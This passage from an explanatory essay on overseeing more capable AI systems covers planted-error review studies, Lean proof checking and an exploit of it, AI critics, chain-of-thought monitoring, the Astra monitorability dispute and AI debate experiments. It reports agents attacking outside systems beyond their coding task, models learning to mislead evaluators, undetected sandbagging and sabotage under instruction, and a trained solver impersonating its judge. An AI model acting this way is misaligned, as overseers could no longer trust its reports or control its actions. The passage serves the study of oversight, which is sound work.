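Scientific papers are harder to check than a factorisation but easier than a decision to close a hospital, because reviewers can compare the methods with known standards but must use judgment about the rest. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper accepted by the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they must sign their reports, and neither made a difference. One group thought they were doing an ordinary review, so the low score probably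 wasn't caused by reviewers knowing they were in a study.

*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how Schroter and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2008, with 607 reviewers and three reports of randomised trials. Each report contained nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report, and they found on average between 2.6 and 3 of the major errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in another study, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results in a fictitious manuscript failed to support its conclusions.

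Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied enough that a modest benefit is still possible. In the one trial that recorded time, trained and untrained reviewers both spent just under two hours on a paper.

These numbers may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has reason enough to reject a paper and may not bother to list the rest. Journals also ask more than one person. If each reviewer had a 25% chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would catch

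1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

of the errors, and eleven would catch about 96%. But reviewers may not miss errors independently. Suppose that half of the errors are visible to half of the reviewers and the other half are visible to none. The average reviewer still catches 25%, yet no number of reviewers will ever find more than half. The wider the expertise gap, the more likely this second pattern becomes, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to overlook the same mistakes.

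A journal that plants no errors cannot learn which pattern it has or how much its reviewers miss. The planted errors provided ground truth, and an overseer of AI systems can do the same by slipping known faults into the work reviewers receive. The results will apply to the faults that people thought to plant.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. Whoever writes a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has to write every definition, statement and step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is like checking whether every move in a recorded chess game was legal, which requires knowing the rules but not why the players made the moves.

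Formalising a proof used to take a lot of labour, because Lean needs everything spelled out, including the obvious steps that proofs for human readers skip and the centuries of published work they rely on. Mathematicians expected to spend years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument and producing 13 million lines of Lean. Reading them at a line a second without stopping would take five months. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. So the formalisation adds little to confidence in this theorem. It matters more for the new proofs that AI systems now produce faster than specialists can referee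 them.

Human checking missed errors in an older and much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles covering roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed AI agents to formalise it in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, took a different route to that result. The theorem held, but some of the published arguments supporting it had been faulty for decades.

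For proofs of this kind, the expertise gap and the volume gap hardly matter. An overseer can accept an argument from a system it has no reason to trust, even if no one on its staff could follow the argument, as long as the checker works and the theorem answers the overseer's question.

### What people must still read

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a correct proof, but Fermat himself had already settled that case in the seventeenth century. Contradictory conditions are worse because they allow any conclusion to be proved. For example, a statement might assume that a is both greater and less than zero, which is true of no number.

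Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only one line of the formalisation, the statement of the theorem. An automatic comparison confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. AI agents wrote the statements of the 29,511 theorems in the proof. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A false statement mostly wastes time, because an agent will fail to prove it and Lean will not accept a final proof that relies on it.

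Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification is harder to state. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), which states the theorem formally without proving it, first has to define the families of groups on the list and 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family. If one of those definitions were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial, but Lean would still accept it. A group theorist therefore has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the 15,000-page proof but still requires expertise that a layperson lacks.

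The proof checker can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a correct proof. Lean can work out what a piece of code does by using its logical definition or by running a compiled version. When Trail of Bits asked for a tiny slice of text from an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the whole text. Together, the two results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch within five days.

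The kernel itself was sound. The trick worked because the proof relied on the compiler, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra axiom. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted it. Buzzard also compiled the code and had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, and Buzzard found nothing suspicious in them. This is very little work compared with reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows where a trick could be hidden.

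### Proofs about software

A formal proof can show that a program has no bugs of a certain kind, which is otherwise hard to establish. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years.

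The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. Such a proof is a much stronger result than passing a fuzz test, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

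However, the guarantees are narrow. They cover 239 test programs running in a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. A library for reading dates could pass while getting every date wrong, unless one of the checks tested for that. To rule this out, someone would have to write down what a correct date is. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows its published specification, but no one has a comparable specification for good medical advice or a sensible budget.

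### AI systems as critics

When formal proof is impossible, an AI critic can still help by pointing out possible flaws in a piece of work. The reviewer can then check whether a particular flaw is real, which is usually easier than judging whether the work is good.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. The experiments also suggested that models sometimes had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques, so a critique that mentioned no flaws was weak evidence that the work was sound.

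McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique computer code, again using planted errors for both training and testing. The models caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code but also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, so the human reviewers mainly helped by rejecting bad criticism.

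By 2026, AI critics were finding errors that specialists had overlooked. The Next Web reports that in July, Claude found flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that experts had reviewed. Trail of Bits discovered the fault in Lean while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. Findings like these can be tested directly, since anyone can try an attack on a cipher or reproduce a contradiction in Lean.

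Critics are harder to use when a finding depends on interpretation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark instead attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. The outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", according to their report, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes. They could verify some individual findings, but no one could easily tell what the agents had missed. Debate is one proposed remedy, but it has its own problems.

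### Training that makes errors persuasive

Unlike the errors in the *BMJ* experiments, an AI system's errors may be selected to fool people, because developers train models on human approval, and people can approve of a wrong answer.

Suppose evaluators review 100 wrong answers, half with an obvious mistake and half with a subtle one. If they catch 70% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, they approve 15 answers with obvious mistakes and 40 with subtle ones. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers that earn a reward then contain subtle mistakes, so training encourages subtle mistakes more than obvious ones. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive people.

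Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long texts were correct, then compared the judgments with the known answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

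The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It can recognise models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not detect this unintended kind of deception.

An expert with a day instead of a few minutes, and the ability to run the programs, would probably be much harder to fool. The models are also two years old. But time pressure is normal in oversight wherever there is a volume gap, and the mechanism does not depend on a particular model. It also applies to AI critics. If people reward critiques that sound convincing, they may end up with critics that are good at sounding convincing. Developers can avoid this where they have ground truth to train on, as with planted bugs, but the problem remains for open-ended judgments, where people most need the help.

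### Reading a model's own reasoning

An overseer can also read how a system arrived at its answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they reply, and a person or another AI system can search this text for mistakes or signs of misconduct. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators found that one agent had noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent's actions alone would have revealed the attack, but not that it had noted this limit.

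A model's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why it might. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, so training gives the model no direct reward for keeping a bad intention out of its reasoning. If people rewarded reasoning that looked good, they would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment on the one record where they might find the problem. OpenAI therefore hid the reasoning of its first such model from users, mainly so that no one would press the company to make it more presentable.

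In July 2025, around forty researchers from the main AI companies and other organisations described monitoring a model's chain of thought as promising but imperfect and fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored this way and to consider the results when deciding whether to release them. That December, OpenAI published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which treats monitorability as depending on both how capable the monitor is and how much the watched model reveals.

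### The dispute over Astra

The first serious public dispute about losing this form of oversight was over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Days earlier, The Information had reported that part of the model used a design called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains the design in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. An ordinary reasoning model passes its calculations through all its layers, writes some text and feeds the text back in. With recurrent depth, a block of layers feeds its output straight back into itself several times, so the model can do more reasoning before it writes anything. This can save a great deal of computing power.

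OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of Astra's release that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. Astra's system card called the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

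OpenAI found these results fairly reassuring. Most of the evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to hide, and the company saw no sign of secret messages within ordinary-looking text. It also judged Astra to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited its use of the new design to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

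Critics were more worried by what Astra could do without writing anything down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about the design was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that competitors might take the method further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard.

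The two sides mostly agree that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. They disagree much more about the cause and about what other companies will do. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. All three result from making models more capable and useful, so a ban on recurrent depth would slow the decline but not stop it.

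The claim that Astra behaves better also depends partly on the monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought and its actions. If the monitors in the simulation did the same, fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or less evidence of it in the text. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour Astra, but an outsider cannot tell from the number of flags how much of the improvement is real.

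Pachocki hopes to supplement the written reasoning with monitors that directly read a model's internal activity. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic testing its alignment methods, also expects auditors to need such techniques to keep up. The detector in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also read internal activity, but it missed errors that no one had planted. People who use such monitors will need test cases where they already know what the model was doing, and some should involve faults that arose unintentionally in training.

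## Setting experts against one another

A critic with nothing at stake may stop looking after the first flaw, or report flaws that do not exist. A rival who wins by exposing mistakes has a reason to keep looking, and the expert being criticised has a reason to refute any false objections. Courts use this arrangement when each side in a lawsuit hires its own expert, and AI researchers have proposed a version of it called debate. The judge has to decide whether each alleged mistake is real, but does not have to find the mistakes herself.

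### Evidence that one side would hide

Suppose a city is buying a second-hand ferry whose condition is between 1 (scrap) and 10 (as new). The seller has a surveyor's report, which it can show or withhold but cannot forge. A shrewd buyer can learn the ferry's condition from the seller alone. The seller of a 10 will show the report. A seller who keeps quiet must then have a 9 or worse, so the seller of a 9 also shows the report to avoid being grouped with the sellers of worse ferries. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until silence can only mean a 1.

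The economists Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between experts may be unnecessary if the decision maker assumes the worst about whatever an expert withholds. But someone buying a ferry, for example, can only do this if she knows that the seller has a report on it, what the report could contain and which way the seller is biased. A naive buyer who sees no report and assumes the ferry is average will overpay if it is worse than that.

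Suppose a rival shipyard has the same report and gains whenever the city thinks less of the ferry. The seller will show the report if the ferry is an 8, and the rival will show it if the ferry is a 2. Either way, the naive buyer learns the truth without having to work out anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition does not help an ignorant decision maker in general, but that it can make up for her ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who also study competition in persuasion, restate the condition as a requirement that someone wants the truth known, whatever it is.

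That condition often fails. Two companies that sell similar painkillers may both know of a side effect their products share, and neither gains by publishing it. The ferry seller could also pay the shipyard to keep quiet. Even without collusion, the buyer must be able to read the report and trust that it is genuine. If the evidence is a long technical argument, both sides can produce one, and she again has to judge work she does not understand.

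### Why advocates search harder

The surveyor's report already existed, but usually someone has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why an institution would hire two partisans to look for it instead of one neutral investigator.

Suppose a minister plans a medium-sized dam. There may be evidence for building a bigger one, and there may be evidence for building none. A search for either kind costs the searcher 10 and succeeds a quarter of the time. If only one kind turns up, the minister changes the plan accordingly. If both turn up, they cancel out and the plan stays the same, as it does when neither turns up. The minister cannot see how hard people search and can only tie their pay to the final decision.

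A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when the plan changes has a 1/4 chance of the bonus after one search and a 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance after two. The second search raises the chance by only 1/8, because its result may cancel the first one's. The bonus has to be 80 to make that search worth its cost of 10, so the minister expects to pay 3/8 × 80 = 30 for two searches that cost 20. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not raise the chance at all, and no bonus would make it worthwhile.

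Suppose the minister hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only when the decision goes that advocate's way. An advocate who searches wins 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of the time, and one who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about 53 is enough to make each search, and the minister expects to pay 20 in total, which is what the work costs. Advocates are cheaper because the minister never has to pay anyone to undermine their own findings.

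In this example the minister can promise the bonuses in advance. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who receive no such payments and care about the decision itself. They found that an opponent can make an expert search less, and that the decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. So whether rivalry makes experts investigate more depends on how they are rewarded.

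### Rival experts in court

The parties to a lawsuit usually have opposed interests, but the judge may be unable to verify what their experts tell her. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal trial judges criteria for deciding which scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit. The criteria include whether the theory can be tested and refuted, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, whether the field generally accepts it, and the method's known or potential error rate.

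Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% understood error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance, which a judge can establish by asking who agrees with the expert. According to *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014), earlier research also found that judges have trouble with error rates and use them less than the other criteria.

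The survey may make judges look worse than they are in court, because an interview tests only what they already know. In court, they can learn from two opposing lawyers over several days.

Federal judges became stricter about expert evidence in the 1990s. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys from 1991 and 1998. The share of judges who had admitted all the expert evidence in their most recent civil trial fell from 75% to 59%. The judges' most common complaint was that experts abandoned objectivity and advocated for whoever had hired them. But excluding more evidence does not show that judges have become better at telling good evidence from bad.

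An opposing expert may not help jurors recognise flawed research. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors expert testimony based on sound or flawed research, sometimes followed by an opposing expert. The second expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at recognising the flawed research. Such a jury would reject more sound research as well as more flawed research.

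Nobody knows how often courts get contested science right, because there is seldom a known answer to check their decisions against. AI debate is easier to study, since researchers can hold debates about questions whose answers they know.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play a game. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that a system will learn that honesty wins by playing against itself many times. This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the trained system can then answer questions without a debate.

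The game differs from a trial in two ways. The debaters can choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can win by refuting a single statement, even if the opponent made several good ones.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but Alice says 19. At each step she must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob must say which half is wrong.

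| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and, at the end, whether 51 is prime. It is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. If she had put the extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have challenged her count there. For the numbers up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 steps, while a judge working alone would have to count about 50 million primes.

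Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a general version of this result. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone. If one expert proposes answers, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as the factors of a large number. If two debaters play perfectly, she can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call these three classes of problems P, NP and PSPACE. In the shortest debate, the judge accepts a claim q if

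∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice has an argument x that convinces the judge H whatever Bob replies (y). Longer debates add further arguments and replies.

Debate might also help with the volume gap. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript. The number of bits she must read grows with the logarithm of the size of the question, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading.

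These theorems assume perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes on the small steps. Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%.

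They were less sure about human judges. People might reject a true argument because it conflicts with something they already believe, and they often struggle to judge arguments about probability.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could tell which half of the range was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. If Bob guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim, and Alice will win with a false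 answer.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen in experimental debates without anyone planning it.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But this gives up the main advantage of a short debate, because the author of a large program would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works.

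*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a form of debate that stays short but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. If she is right about the direction, her reward depends on how far off his estimate was.

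In the factoring example, if only one of the ten ranges contains a factor and Bob doesn't know which, he can give each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. If the claim she picks is true, as it probably is, his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice can't earn much unless she knows where the factor is, so she gains little from an argument that confuses both sides.

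However, some honest arguments no longer win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of many steps. The guarantee for honest provers covers only *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, because reversing it would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, because a single wrong step invalidates it.

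The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the protocol breaks claims into parts. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for the claim about the drug but only 1/100,000,000 for the proof, which would be hard to use in training. The procedure also rejects true claims that have no stable argument, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. These limits make the method more promising for empirical science and law, which combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, than for long deductions.

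The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when the verdict is correct, honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose information that they should not.

### Judges who lack information

Many debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text from her. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long passage write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, then tried to pick the right answer. Reading one or two rounds of arguments did not make them significantly more accurate.

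Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), human debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after *consultancy*, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time. Debates between GPT-4 systems showed no such benefit. But in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), debates between AI systems raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

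In both successful experiments, judges could tell which quotations came from the text, so they had evidence that neither side could forge. That may explain much of the benefit of debate. When Khan and colleagues let judges see the text, debate had less of an advantage, so it may have helped mainly by giving judges the relevant passages.

Judges without the text can also be swayed by rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who committed the crime in detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias: anchoring the judge on an early impression, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or writing at length. The 369 human judges each judged one debate and had not read the story. The techniques shifted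 verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulative side, and those who did were less likely to believe it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

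Such tricks would probably succeed less often by chance than they did in the experiment, because Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use them and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. But training debaters on a judge's verdicts also favors any trick that sways the judge.

### Judges who lack skill

An overseer less capable than the system may have all the relevant material and still be unable to solve the problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included such problems in mathematics, coding and logic in their tests of debate. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

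Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. In their experiment, one AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was a version without the critic. They scored judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate helped in three of the five pairings:

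| Debaters and judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic | Correct verdicts in debate where judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
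| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. The size of the expertise gap does not explain the results, since debate helped where the gap was widest.

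When debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Still, the judges had to be able and willing to test a specific objection, not just decide which speaker sounded convincing.

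Human judges often begin with the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate helped people judge controversial claims more accurately than a single AI adviser did. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

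The debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% they would have achieved by guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance. When three copies of one model deliberated, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Replacing scarce human judges with cheaper AI systems can therefore remove the benefit of debate.

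### When the judge falls further behind

If debate works as Irving and colleagues hoped, more skilled debaters should make the judge more accurate, even though they are also better at misleading her. Some evidence from hidden-text experiments supports this. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better in debates between human experts than in debates between the less skilled GPT-4 systems, while in consultancy the more skilled advisers made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But when debaters can quote a text, the more skilled ones may just be better at finding the right passage, which would be little help to a judge who could not understand it.

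Training is a harder test, because a system has many chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions and did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could tell when the model was improving and when it was only fooling the judge.

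Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, with the critic winning whenever the solver lost, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

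One model played both solver and critic, so the two roles could have colluded, but training with opposed rewards overrode the model's instructions. The model became adversarial as a critic even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers as a solver. This is a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

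They then widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The model learned to fool this judge sooner. One critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply slowed it further, so that accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a single critique. This is the most direct evidence that more debate can compensate for a weaker judge. But the critic also invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations.

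The success also depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will end with debaters fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems and found that solutions improved but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

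Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four oversight games and found that debate worked best when the overseer was less capable than the system it oversaw, though all four became less reliable as the gap grew. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production.

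Better critics may not be enough to change that. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set the critic's rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

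## Hiring outside auditors and inspectors

An overseer can pay someone else to reach a verdict, whereas a judge in a debate hears from experts but must decide herself. For example, a bank that lends to a factory usually relies on a *third-party auditor* to count the stock in the warehouse. A third-party auditor is an outside body that examines the overseen party and reports to someone else. It has expertise that the bank lacks, and the time to use it. It may also get access that the bank can't, because a company will often open its books to one accountant sworn to secrecy but not to every lender and competitor.

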